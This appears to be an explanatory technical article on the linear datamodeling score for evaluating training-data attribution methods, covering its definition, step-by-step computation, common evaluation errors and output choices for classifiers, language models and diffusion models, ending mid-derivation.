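# The linear datamodeling score for evaluating training-data attribution

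## What the linear datamodeling score measures and why it was proposed

Training-data attribution is the study of how training examples affect a machine learning model's behavior. An attribution method gives each training example a score for its effect on one chosen output of the model. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how good these attribution scores are. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data and check how well the attribution scores predict the order of the retrained models' outputs. Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced the LDS in *TRAK* (2023). *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes it as standard practice in the field, although the retraining takes so much computation that the LDS is limited to fairly small models.

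### Models, queries and attribution scores

Suppose a network trained to classify pictures from 50,000 labelled photographs gives a new photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for the label "cat". To find out what that probability would have been without 500 of the training photographs, one can retrain the network, running the same training procedure from scratch on the remaining photographs. An attribution method estimates that probability without retraining for each change to the training data.

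The cat photograph is the query, the example whose output the researcher wants to explain. The model output is the single number the researcher records for the query. It may be the loss (the error that training reduces) or a margin such as log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. For p = 0.9, the margin is about 2.2.

Training also depends on a random seed, which fixes choices such as the network's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the examples. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models, so the model output for a given training set is random, and an attribution method can at best explain its average over seeds. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) stress in *Datamodels* that attribution in this sense concerns all the models the training procedure might produce from the data, not a single trained network.

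Leaving out a small part of the training data can change a model's predictions. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes with 50,000 training examples. For about half of the test images they sampled, leaving out some 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make retrained networks misclassify the test image on average.

Several attribution methods recur in published comparisons, and they rest on quite different ideas:

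- Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted from robust statistics, estimate how the output would shift if one training example counted slightly more or less. The calculation needs the curvature of the training loss (its matrix of second derivatives), which is unmanageably large for a neural network; EK-FAC is an approximation of that curvature.
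- TracIn compares the direction in which the training example pushes the model's parameters with the direction in which the query would push them, and adds up the agreement over checkpoints saved during training.
- TRAK, Park and colleagues' own method, treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection and applies a classical formula for logistic regression, averaging over several trained models.
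- SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, developed, approximates the effect of an example as it passes through the successive steps of training. It cuts the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as statistically steady within each.
- Representation similarity scores a training example by how closely the network's internal features for it match those for the query, with a minus sign if the labels differ.
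- Datamodels are functions fitted on many retrained models that predict a query's output from which training examples were included.

### The trouble with earlier tests

Different attribution methods give different scores for the same network and query, so users need a way to decide which to trust. People often judged a method by looking at the training images it scored highest. If the top images for a cat were similar cats, the method seemed to work. Park and colleagues consider this a useful sanity check, but subjective and unreliable. In their experiments, representation similarity and methods based on matching gradients often picked out convincing-looking examples, but their scores were poor predictors of what happened on retraining. This can happen because a training image that closely resembles the query may still be dispensable if the training set contains many others like it.

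A more objective check treats attribution scores as estimates of some true quantity and measures the error. The obvious candidate is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the output when one retrains with a single example removed. Another is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that averages an example's contribution over training sets of every size. Park and colleagues' objection here is cost. Exact leave-one-out effects for CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 retrainings with one seed each, and exact Shapley values vastly more. (In neural networks the effect of one example also tends to disappear in the variation between seeds.)

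Researchers have also judged attribution methods by their usefulness for other tasks, such as finding mislabelled training data or choosing which examples to label next. Park and colleagues accept such results as a proxy but object that they depend too heavily on the details of the task, which makes it hard to compare methods across problems. Bae and colleagues add that the link between these tasks and predicting the effect of a change in the data is often unclear, so progress on one may not carry over to the other.

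*TRAK* reports an experiment on language models that gives some support to this objection. The benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, consists of short texts annotated with the facts they express. Researchers fine-tune a language model on the texts, and an attribution method is then used to rank the texts, ideally placing those that express a given fact above the rest. Methods are scored by mean reciprocal rank, which equals 1 when a correct text always comes first. BM25, a keyword-search formula that does not use the model, scored 0.77, while TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09.

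Park and colleagues then removed texts from the training data and fine-tuned the model again. Removing the texts that TRAK ranked highest cut the model's accuracy on the affected questions by 34%. Removing BM25's choices reduced accuracy by less than half as much, as did removing the texts that annotators had marked as stating the facts. This suggests that TRAK was better than BM25 at identifying the texts the model had learned from, although BM25 was better at finding texts that stated the facts.

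Retrieval tests are still useful for finding a source that supports a generated sentence, a search problem that Park and colleagues distinguish from tracing what caused the sentence. Retrieval benchmarks remain in use alongside the LDS. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that targets based on retraining are affected by randomness in training, so agreement with them does not guarantee better retrieval.

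### From datamodels to a general test

Park and colleagues took their alternative from *Datamodels*, a paper by largely the same group. In it, Ilyas and colleagues asked whether a model's output on a query could be predicted solely from which examples were in its training set. They wrote each subset of the training data as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per training example, and looked for a simple function from that string to the output. This is an ordinary prediction problem in which each subset is an input, the output of a model trained on it is the target, and fresh subsets can be used to test the predictions.

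For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. For each query, they then fitted a linear function that assigns a weight to every training example and predicts the network's output by adding up the weights of the examples in its training subset. To test these predictions, they drew new subsets, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the outputs for each subset. The predicted and actual outputs had a Pearson correlation above 0.99.

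An LDS of 0.3 is not directly comparable to that 0.99. *Datamodels* pooled many queries in its comparison, and some images are much easier to classify than others, so part of the agreement comes from distinguishing easy queries from hard ones. The LDS excludes this effect because it compares subsets for one query at a time.

Park and colleagues noticed that the same test works for weights from any attribution method. The attribution scores of the examples in a subset can be added up, and the sum used to predict the output of a model trained on that subset. They justify adding the scores by pointing out that the vast majority of attribution methods already treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' importances. Datamodels fit their weights directly to the outputs of retrained models, so they serve as a kind of ideal comparison, which Park and colleagues call an "oracle", though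 fitting them requires thousands of retrained models.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

The last step is to choose a measure of agreement between predictions and outputs. The Pearson correlation of two lists of numbers is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals −1 or 1 only when the paired values lie exactly on a straight line.

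The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. One replaces the smallest number in each list by 1, the next smallest by 2 and so on, and then correlates. With M pairs, no ties, and dⱼ for the difference between the two ranks of pair j, this reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σⱼ dⱼ² / (M(M² − 1)).

When there are ties the short formula needs a correction, but the Pearson correlation of the ranks still holds as the definition, as MathWorld's *Spearman Rank Correlation Coefficient* explains. An example with invented numbers for five subsets:

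| Subset | Additive prediction | Retrained output | Ranks | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3 and 3 | 0 |
| D | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| E | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5 and 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The Pearson correlation of the raw numbers is 0.82. If the output for subset D had been 30 instead of 3, the ranks and the Spearman correlation would not have changed, but the Pearson correlation would have dropped to 0.35. This resistance to extreme values is the usual argument for using ranks. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman correlation coefficients across distributions and sample sizes* (de Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016) recommends Pearson for light-tailed data and Spearman where extreme values are common.

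Neither coefficient depends on the scale or zero point of the predictions, so a method isn't penalized if its sums are all ten times too large. Spearman also doesn't penalize a curved relationship as long as the order is right.

The standard LDS uses Spearman. Vary and colleagues also define a Pearson version, which is easier to handle in derivations, and convert between them by assuming that predictions and expected outputs jointly follow a normal distribution. In that case

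Spearman = (6/π) · arcsin(Pearson/2),

which turns a Pearson correlation of 0.50 into a Spearman correlation of 0.48. The choice seems to matter little in practice: across 220 combinations of dataset, attribution method and amount of averaging, they found differences of about 0.02 at most.

### The definition

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well an attribution method predicts the way a model's output on a query varies when the model is trained on different random subsets of the training data. The method's prediction for each subset is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation, across subsets, between these sums and the model's expected output on the query after training on each subset, averaged over queries.

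In symbols, let τᵢ(q) be the attribution score of training example i for query q. Let S₁, S₂ and so on up to number M be random subsets, each containing the same fraction α of the training set. The additive prediction for a subset S is

g(q, S) = Σ τᵢ(q), summed over the examples i in S,

and F(q, S) is the model output for q after training on S, averaged over seeds. Then

LDS(q) = Spearman correlation of g(q, Sⱼ) and F(q, Sⱼ) over j = 1, …, M,

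and the LDS of the method is the mean of LDS(q) over all queries.

A value of 1 means that the sums rank the subsets perfectly for every query. Useless attribution scores give values around 0, though the value for a single query varies by chance. According to MathWorld, the Spearman coefficient for unrelated data has a variance of 1/(M − 1), so its standard deviation is about 0.1 with 100 subsets.

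Published versions of the definition differ slightly in how they treat F. Park and colleagues write F as if training were deterministic, to keep the notation simple, but average over seeds when they compute it. Bae and colleagues include the average over seeds in the formula. Any real evaluation estimates F from a limited number of retrainings. Vary and colleagues distinguish the empirical LDS, computed from the M sampled subsets, from the population LDS, computed from all possible subsets of the same size.

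The formula also assumes that a positive attribution score means including the example raises the output. Park and colleagues follow this convention, defining a leave-one-out effect as the output with the example minus the output without it. Bae and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so scores that follow their convention need a change of sign before they are summed. Otherwise, a good method will get a strongly negative LDS.

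Because g is a plain sum, the LDS can evaluate a method only through its individual scores. Some methods instead predict the effect of a whole group directly, accounting for examples that reinforce or duplicate one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore reports both the LDS of the individual scores and the Spearman correlation of the direct predictions, using the same subsets.

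## Computing the score step by step

Retraining models takes most of the compute in an LDS evaluation. The retraining doesn't depend on the attribution method, so one set of retrained models can test any number of methods. Park and colleagues set the usual protocol, which uses 100 subsets that each contain half the training data, five seeds per subset and 2,000 queries. This requires 500 training runs per dataset.

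The whole procedure is short when written as pseudocode:

```
Inputs: training set D with n examples, and a set of queries
        TRAIN(data, seed), the training procedure
        f(model, q), the model output for query q
        tau[q, i], the attribution score of example i for query q
        alpha, the subset fraction
        M, the number of subsets
        R, the number of seeds per subset

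k = alpha * n, rounded to a whole number

for j = 1 to M:
    S[j] = k different examples, drawn at random from D
    for r = 1 to R:
        model = TRAIN(S[j], seed[j, r])
        for each query q:
            y[q, j, r] = f(model, q)

for each query q:
    for j = 1 to M:
        F[j] = mean of y[q, j, r] over r
        g[j] = sum of tau[q, i] over the examples i in S[j]
    lds[q] = Spearman(g, F)      # M pairs, one per subset

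LDS = mean of lds[q] over all queries
```

### Drawing subsets and retraining

All subsets have the same size, and every set of that size is equally likely to be drawn. For CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, each subset has 25,000 of the 50,000 images. Subsets may overlap, but no example appears twice in the same subset.

Saving the list of examples in each subset is important because the attribution scores must later be matched to the right examples. If the attribution code has shuffled or filtered the training set in the meantime, the score in position 17 may belong to a different image from number 17 in the subset list, in which case every method will score around zero.

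Each retraining run should start the same way the original model did. A network that started from random parameters gets new random ones, and a fine-tuned model starts again from its pretrained checkpoint. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, Vary and colleagues fine-tuned every copy from the same checkpoint, so the seed controlled only the order of the data and the dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

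Each run can use a different seed, or all subsets can share the same R seeds. Vary and colleagues used separate seeds for their image classifier and their text classifier, but shared them across subsets for GPT-2. Sharing does no harm if a seed shifts a query's output by the same amount on every subset, since a constant shift doesn't affect a correlation. But if a seed affects some subsets more than others, sharing seeds makes the results for different subsets dependent on each other, which using separate seeds avoids.

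The training runs are independent, so they can run in parallel. For larger evaluations, the best approach is to save the subset lists first and then train each subset's model as a separate job, according to *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, a page in the documentation for quanda, a library that evaluates attribution methods.

Each retrained model then processes every query, and the evaluator records one number for each pair of model and query. Park and colleagues record the margin for classifiers, but other outputs can be used. Extra queries take little compute because they require no more training. With 500 models and 2,000 queries, the evaluator stores a million numbers. These numbers don't depend on the attribution method, so quanda has a function that computes the subset models' outputs once and saves them for later evaluations.

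### From outputs to a score

The next step is to average each query's outputs over the R seeds, which leaves one retrained output per subset. Averaging reduces training noise but doesn't eliminate it, and statistical corrections exist for the noise that remains.

The attribution scores should come from other models. EK-FAC, for instance, normally uses a model trained on the full training set, while TRAK uses several models trained on random halves of it. In their analysis, Vary and colleagues assume that the randomness in the attribution scores is independent of the randomness in retraining, and they point out that this is easy to arrange by using different seeds.

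One matrix multiplication gives all the additive predictions. The first matrix contains the attribution scores, with a row for each query and a column for each training example. The second has a row for each training example and a column for each subset, with a 1 where the subset contains the example and a 0 elsewhere. Each entry of their product is the prediction for one query and one subset. For 2,000 queries and 50,000 training examples, the first matrix contains 100 million scores and takes up about 400 megabytes in 32-bit precision.

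Each query now has M additive predictions and M retrained outputs, and the Spearman correlation between them is its LDS. The correlation is undefined if all the predictions are equal, which can happen when a method sets small scores to zero and no nonzero scores remain for that query. Vary and colleagues count a correlation as zero when the predictions or the outputs are all equal. Many software packages return "not a number" instead, and leaving those queries out of the average would inflate the result for a method that gave no useful predictions on them.

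The last step is to average the scores over queries. Park and colleagues choose their 2,000 queries at random from the validation set and report the average with a confidence interval that reflects the random choice of subsets.

### A worked example

Suppose there are six training examples, and an attribution method gives them these scores for one query: a = 4, b = 2, c = 1, d = 0, e = −1 and f = −3. The evaluator draws five subsets of three examples and retrains the model twice on each. (All the numbers are invented.)

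| Subset | Sum of scores | Output, seed 1 | Output, seed 2 | Mean output | Rank of sum | Rank of mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, f | 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4 | 3 |
| a, c, d | 5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5 | 5 |
| b, d, e | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3 | 4 |
| c, e, f | −3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| a, e, f | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |

The sums and the mean outputs rank the five subsets in the same order, except for one adjacent pair. {a, b, f} has a higher sum than {b, d, e} but a lower mean output. Each of these two subsets has a rank difference of 1, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9.

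Both subsets in the swapped pair contain b, so the comparison between them depends on the other two examples in each. According to the scores, the subset with a and f should have an output 2 higher than the subset with d and e, but after retraining its output was 0.2 lower. The method may have scored one of the four examples wrongly, their effects may not be additive, or the difference may be training noise. With the second seed alone, the correlation would have been 0.7.

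A full evaluation repeats the calculation for every query, with new attribution scores each time but the same subsets and retrained models. If a second query had a correlation of 0.5, the LDS averaged over the two queries would be 0.7.

### What the score cannot detect

The LDS doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so multiplying all of a query's scores by a positive constant doesn't change it. Neither does adding a constant to every score. If each score in the example goes up by 10, each sum goes up by 30, because each subset has three training examples. In general, adding c to every score adds cαn to every additive prediction.

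The LDS therefore tests whether a method ranks subsets correctly, not whether it gets the size of the effects right. In the example, the sums for the best and worst subsets differ by 8, but their retrained outputs differ by 1.8. A straight line fitted to the five points has a slope of about 0.23, so the method overstates differences between subsets more than fourfold. Anyone who needs to know how far a prediction will move should check this slope or measure the prediction error directly. When Ilyas and colleagues tested influence estimates as predictors of model outputs, they reported the mean squared error where appropriate, as well as the Spearman correlation.

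The constants can also differ between queries, because the LDS computes a separate correlation for each query. A method's scores could be a thousand times too large for one query and correct for another without lowering its LDS. A high LDS is therefore not evidence that the method can predict for which of two queries the model's output would change more if some training data were removed.

Because adding a constant to every score leaves the LDS unchanged, the LDS cannot test whether an individual score has the right sign. Example f has a score of −3, which implies that the model would do better on this query without it. Adding 10 to every score changes f's score to 7, which implies the opposite, but the LDS stays the same. Subsets of equal size differ only by exchanging some examples for others, so comparing them can show that f is worse for the query than a, but not whether including f is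 better or worse than leaving it out without a replacement. A user who wants to delete harmful training examples has to test this separately by removing them and retraining.

Adding a constant to every score can change the LDS if the subsets vary in size. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes an attribution method, gives a "retention probability" of 0.3 for the subsets in its pretraining experiments. If each example is kept or dropped independently, subset sizes will vary. With 50,000 examples and a probability of one half, the size has a standard deviation of about 112. The constant then adds more to the sums for larger subsets. If the scores averaged zero before and the constant equals their standard deviation, half of the variance in the additive predictions will come from subset size. This could raise or lower the LDS, depending on how the output changes with the amount of training data.

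### Reversed signs

The sign convention of the scores has to match the recorded output. Many methods give positive scores to examples that help the model on the query, which works for the margin but not the loss, because the loss falls as the model improves.

Influence functions are a common case. The usual formula for the score of training example zᵢ on query q is

τᵢ(q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ),

where ∇L(q) and ∇L(zᵢ) are the gradients of the loss for the query and the training example, and H is the curvature matrix of the training loss. Giving zᵢ slightly more weight in training moves the parameters in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ). The query's loss then changes in proportion to −τᵢ(q), so a positive score means that training on zᵢ lowers the loss. Park and colleagues can use these scores unchanged because they compare them with margins.

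If an evaluation records the query's loss, as in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), scores must be positive for examples that raise the loss, so the formula above needs a minus sign in front. Vary and colleagues avoid this sign change in their GPT-2 experiments by recording the negative of the loss, so that higher values are better for all their models.

A sign error is easy to notice when a method that should score 0.4 scores −0.4. A score of −0.03 is more ambiguous, since it could come from a weak method with the wrong sign or from a useless method.

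Using a few training examples as their own queries is a way to check the sign of the scores without retraining. Training on an example should help the model on that example, so its score for itself should have the sign that means improvement. With the influence formula, this score is always positive if H is positive definite (the curvature it represents is upward in every direction).

Taking the absolute value of each query's correlation is a bad way to fix the sign, because with 100 subsets a useless method would then score about 0.08 on average instead of 0. That is higher than the LDS of 0.056 that Park and colleagues measured for TracIn on CIFAR-10.

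### Correlating across queries

If a program pools the query-subset pairs from all queries and computes a single correlation, a method also gets credit for telling easy queries from hard ones. Suppose there are three subsets and two queries, one easy and one hard. For the easy query, the sums are 10, 11 and 12 and the retrained margins are 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0. For the hard query, the sums are 1, 2 and 3 and the margins are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0. The method ranks the subsets in exactly the reverse order for both queries, so its LDS is −1. But the Spearman correlation over all six pairs is +0.54, because both the sums and the margins are higher for the easy query.

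The same thing happens if the axes of the output array are swapped and the program correlates over queries for each subset. The resulting score can be very high even for a useless method.

The evaluator can detect both versions of the mistake by randomly shuffling the retrained outputs among the subsets, using the same shuffle for every query, and recomputing the score. A correctly computed LDS should fall to around zero, because the sums are no longer paired with outputs from the same subsets. A correlation that comes from differences between queries will hardly change.

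### Reusing the evaluation models

The retrained models are a test set for the attribution method. If they also help produce the attribution scores, the LDS will be too high.

A datamodel needs different subsets for fitting and for testing. A datamodel for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 weights, so if it is fitted to only 100 subsets, it can reproduce all 100 retrained outputs exactly. Its LDS on those subsets would be 1, even if the outputs were random numbers. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* uses separate subsets in a small experiment with the training data in eight groups. The datamodel is fitted to 128 observations and tested on four-group subsets that were not among them.

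Choosing a method's settings by their LDS is a milder form of the same error, and the amount of inflation depends on how many settings are tried. If someone tried ten useless settings with independent results and kept the best one for each query, the average correlation with 100 subsets would be about 0.15. Choosing one setting for all queries usually inflates the score much less, because some of the chance errors cancel when averaged over queries.

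On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger image collection with 1,000 classes, TRAK sets most scores to zero and keeps the same number of non-zero scores for every query. This works well there because each query seems to depend on only a few training examples. Park and colleagues chose the number for CIFAR-10 by comparing the LDS for different values on the models that had already produced the TRAK scores. Those models had been trained on random halves of the data, so they could serve as a small tuning set. Overfitting to them might lead to a poor choice, but it would not inflate the final LDS on the evaluation models.

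The paper calls it "cheating" to use additional models to tune the number of scores kept per query, partly because it compares methods by how many trained models each one needs, and models used only for tuning would have to count. The ImageNet experiments used no tuning and kept 1,000 scores per query because each class has about 1,300 training images.

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), a benchmark study of several methods across several datasets, found that many of them are sensitive to their settings. Tuning on the LDS can require hundreds or thousands of retrained models, so the study proposes a substitute measure for choosing the strength of regularization (a term that stabilizes the calculation) without retraining. Someone who tunes on the LDS can divide the subsets into two groups, choose the settings on the first and report the score on the second. A much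 lower score on the second group suggests overfitting.

### Differences in training settings

Attribution scores describe the effect of data under a particular training procedure. Bae and colleagues define the LDS using the same hyperparameters, such as the optimizer and number of epochs (passes through the data), for the attribution scores and the retrained models. If the retraining code uses a different learning rate or leaves out data augmentation, the evaluation tests the scores against models they don't describe.

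This error is harder to spot than the others because it tends to produce a plausible score that is a bit too low. It may also change the ranking of methods if some rely more on the details of training. One way to check for it is to run the retraining code on the full training set with several seeds and compare the resulting models' outputs on the queries with those of the model used for attribution. That model's outputs should differ from the others about as much as the others differ among themselves.

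Training on a subset unavoidably differs in some ways from training on the full set. Vary and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 models for 24 epochs in batches of 512 images, which gives a model about 1,170 parameter updates on half the data and about 2,340 on the full set. Keeping the number of updates the same would mean showing the model each image twice as many times. Whether the number of epochs or the number of updates is fixed, it is important to use the same rule for all the subsets and to state it.

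Reproducing a known result is a good test of the whole pipeline, although papers don't always report every setting. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library that can calculate the LDS. To check their code, the team repeated an earlier experiment that fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They matched all the hyperparameters except the batch size, which the earlier paper had not specified, and a small optimizer constant that affected the results. With 400 retrained models and 50 queries, they got scores comparable to the published ones for three attribution methods. Vary and colleagues did a similar check on their own GPT-2 models and got a score of 0.464 for EK-FAC, compared with a previously reported 0.468.

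## Choosing the model output to predict

An LDS always refers to a particular model output, and changing the output can change the score even if the retrained models stay the same. The usual choice for classifiers is the margin, but language models, image generators and reinforcement learning need other outputs. In diffusion models, the best attribution scores for one output have come from the gradients of a different output.

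### Probability, loss and margin

The simplest output to record for a classifier is 1 if it classifies the query correctly and 0 if it doesn't. But if every retrained network classifies the query correctly, this output is the same for all subsets, so it can't be used to rank them. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that least-squares regression, which they used to fit datamodels, isn't designed for targets with only two values.

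The correct-class probability p, the loss −log p and the margin log(p/(1−p)) all vary continuously, but over different ranges. The probability lies between 0 and 1, the loss has no upper limit, and the margin has no limit in either direction. If p rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the loss hardly changes, but the margin goes up by 2.3, as much as when p rises from 0.5 to 0.91.

One of the two reasons Park and colleagues give for choosing the margin is that, according to earlier theory and experiments, linear datamodels approximate it well. The LDS adds up attribution scores to predict the output, so no method can do well if a sum approximates that output poorly.

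The other reason comes from the way TRAK works. If f is the margin, the loss of a classifier with any number of classes is

L = log(1 + exp(−f)),

which is the loss of a logistic regression with two outcomes, the correct class and everything else. This lets TRAK apply its logistic-regression formula to a linear approximation of f. Otherwise, it might have to treat each pair of classes as a separate problem, which would mean about a million problems for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

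A linear approximation of the loss works less well because the loss is a strongly curved function of f. Raising the margin from −5 to −4 lowers the loss by 0.99, while raising it from 4 to 5 lowers it by only 0.01. Park and colleagues' rule of thumb is to linearize as much of the model's output as possible, but not too much.

Recording margins may favor TRAK over other methods, because TRAK was built around the margin. But matching the recorded output may not be the only reason the margin helps TRAK. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Park and colleagues found TRAK did better with gradients of the margin than with gradients of the loss, even when the LDS used the loss as its output.

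For influence functions computed from one model, using the gradient of the query's loss instead of the gradient of its margin does not change the LDS once the sign is corrected. The loss gradient is −(1−p) times the margin gradient, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so the switch multiplies all of the query's scores by the same number. In an attribution ensemble, however, 1−p differs between models, so a model that is almost certain of the right answer contributes very little if the method uses loss gradients.

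The factor also differs between training examples, so it can change their ranking. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* compares two functions for the training documents, cross-entropy (the usual training loss) and negative log-odds. For the query, it always uses the log-odds of the answer token.

Ilyas and colleagues define the margin slightly differently, as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. (Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities.) Park and colleagues instead subtract the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. With ten classes, this makes their margin lower by at most log 9, or about 2.2, and the two margins are nearly equal when a single wrong class has most of the remaining probability.

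It is best to compute the margin directly from the logits, because in 32-bit arithmetic a probability above about 0.99999997 rounds to 1, which makes the margin infinite. Saving the logits also lets the evaluator calculate the LDS for several outputs without training more models.

### Averaging over seeds

For a single model, the probability, the margin and the negative of the loss always rise and fall together. With one seed per subset, all three therefore rank the subsets identically and give the same LDS for a given set of attribution scores. With more seeds, they can disagree, because the evaluator averages the outputs before ranking them. Suppose two subsets have two seeds each:

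| Subset | Probability, seed 1 | Probability, seed 2 | Mean probability | Mean loss | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 3.45 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.20 |

Subset B has the better mean probability and mean loss, but subset A has the higher mean margin because one of its models is very confident. Mean probability and mean loss can also rank subsets differently. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 have a higher mean than 0.45 and 0.45, but a much worse mean loss (2.31 versus 0.80).

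The choice of output therefore determines which seeds most affect the mean. Very confident models have a large effect on the mean margin, whether they are right or wrong, while the mean loss is sensitive mainly to confident mistakes. Someone who wants to predict how often a classifier will be right may care little about the difference between probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999, and should also check the LDS for the mean probability.

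The standard LDS uses the mean over seeds. Using the median instead is a useful check on the effect of extreme seeds, because a large difference between the two scores suggests that a few unusual models are affecting the result. With an odd number of seeds, the median also ranks the subsets identically for all three outputs.

### Removing a layer from BERT

Park and colleagues also changed a model to make its output easier to predict. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Just before its classification layer, standard BERT applies tanh, a function that squeezes each feature into the range from −1 to 1. Raising the input to tanh from 0 to 1 raises its output by 0.76, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.004, so features near the limits barely respond to changes in the training data.

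Removing the tanh stopped the outputs from saturating and raised the LDS. Park and colleagues note that TRAK can also compute scores for models with the tanh, and that they removed it only to improve the evaluation.

Removing the tanh layer is a bigger change than recording a margin instead of a loss, because it produces different models rather than another measurement of the same ones. TRAK's LDS of 0.416 on QNLI comes from BERT without the tanh, so it doesn't measure how well TRAK predicts the behavior of standard BERT, for which the score would probably be lower. The comparison between attribution methods is still fair, since they were all tested on the modified models.

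Removing the tanh can be justified because a low LDS on saturated outputs is hard to interpret. The attribution scores might be wrong, or the outputs might vary so little between subsets that training noise determines their order. But a user who needs predictions for standard BERT should keep the tanh and accept the lower score.

### Language models and image–caption models

For language models, the usual output is the loss on a text, which is the negative log-probability of its tokens (words or pieces of words). *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses this loss for GPT-2, the margin for other classifiers and the absolute error for regression. The paper notes that some outputs work better than others in practice.

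Summing the loss over a query's tokens gives the same LDS as averaging it, because the query has the same number of tokens for every retrained model. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, can give a different LDS when there are several seeds per subset, because seeds with a high loss have more influence on the mean perplexity than on the mean loss.

The loss on a whole text can also hide the part a user cares about. If the question is why the model gives a particular date in a 200-token text, most of the loss comes from other tokens. The loss or log-odds of the date alone would be a better output to predict.

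CLIP is a model that matches images with captions. Its training loss for an image depends on the other captions in the batch, because the model has to pick the right one. Park and colleagues treat this as two classification problems, finding the caption for an image and the image for a caption, and add the two margins to get the output for TRAK. An LDS that uses this output should use the same batch for every retrained model. When Park and colleagues tested the effect of removing training examples from CLIP's data, they instead recorded the similarity between the image and its caption, scaled by the spread of similarities across the dataset.

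### The loss of a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, the network receives an image mixed with random noise and predicts the noise. The amount of noise depends on a timestep, often a number from 1 to 1,000. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise, averaged over timesteps and random draws of noise.

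Zheng and colleagues use this loss as the output for the LDS. The query can be a held-out image or one that the model generated. For each query and retrained model, they average the loss over all 1,000 timesteps and three noise draws per timestep. They use 64 subsets, three seeds per subset and 2,000 queries per dataset, so the evaluation takes more than a billion passes through the network. Extra queries therefore take a lot of compute, unlike in tests of classifiers.

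Averaging over noise draws reduces measurement error, which is separate from the training noise between seeds. Using the same draws for every retrained model reduces the error further with little extra compute, because some draws are harder than others for all the models.

A low loss on an image means that the model removes noise from it well, which is not the same as being likely to generate it. Log-probability measures that likelihood directly, but *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) found that the log-probability of a given generated image was almost constant whichever half of the training data was removed, as long as the remaining set was large enough, which leaves an attribution method little variation to predict.

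### Gradients of a different function

Zheng and colleagues found by accident that when the output to predict is the diffusion loss, gradients of other functions gave better attribution scores than gradients of the loss itself. Their method, D-TRAK, leaves out TRAK's weighting term and replaces the loss with a function such as the squared size of the predicted noise. The squared size doesn't depend on the actual noise, so it doesn't measure whether the prediction is right.

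The table shows the LDS for both methods, with the diffusion loss as the recorded output and gradients averaged over 100 timesteps. CIFAR-2 here consists of 5,000 images of cars and horses. (Park and colleagues use the same name for a set of cats and dogs.) The ArtBench datasets contain paintings in two or five styles.

| Dataset | TRAK, held-out images | D-TRAK, held-out images | TRAK, generated images | D-TRAK, generated images |
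|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 0.236 | 0.337 | 0.159 | 0.257 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.136 | 0.206 | 0.103 | 0.161 |
| ArtBench-2 | 0.273 | 0.324 | 0.200 | 0.265 |
| ArtBench-5 | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.195 | 0.239 |

D-TRAK also did better than TRAK in a test that didn't use the LDS. Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 training images with the highest scores for a generated image, retrained the model and generated the image again from the same random seed. On CIFAR-2, the median distance between the old and new images was 8.97 for D-TRAK and 5.90 for TRAK.

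Their tentative explanation starts from the two gradients. If ε is the actual noise and ε̂ is the network's prediction, then, before averaging over timesteps and draws,

gradient of the loss = 2(ε̂ − ε)ᵀ∇ε̂
gradient of the squared size = 2ε̂ᵀ∇ε̂.

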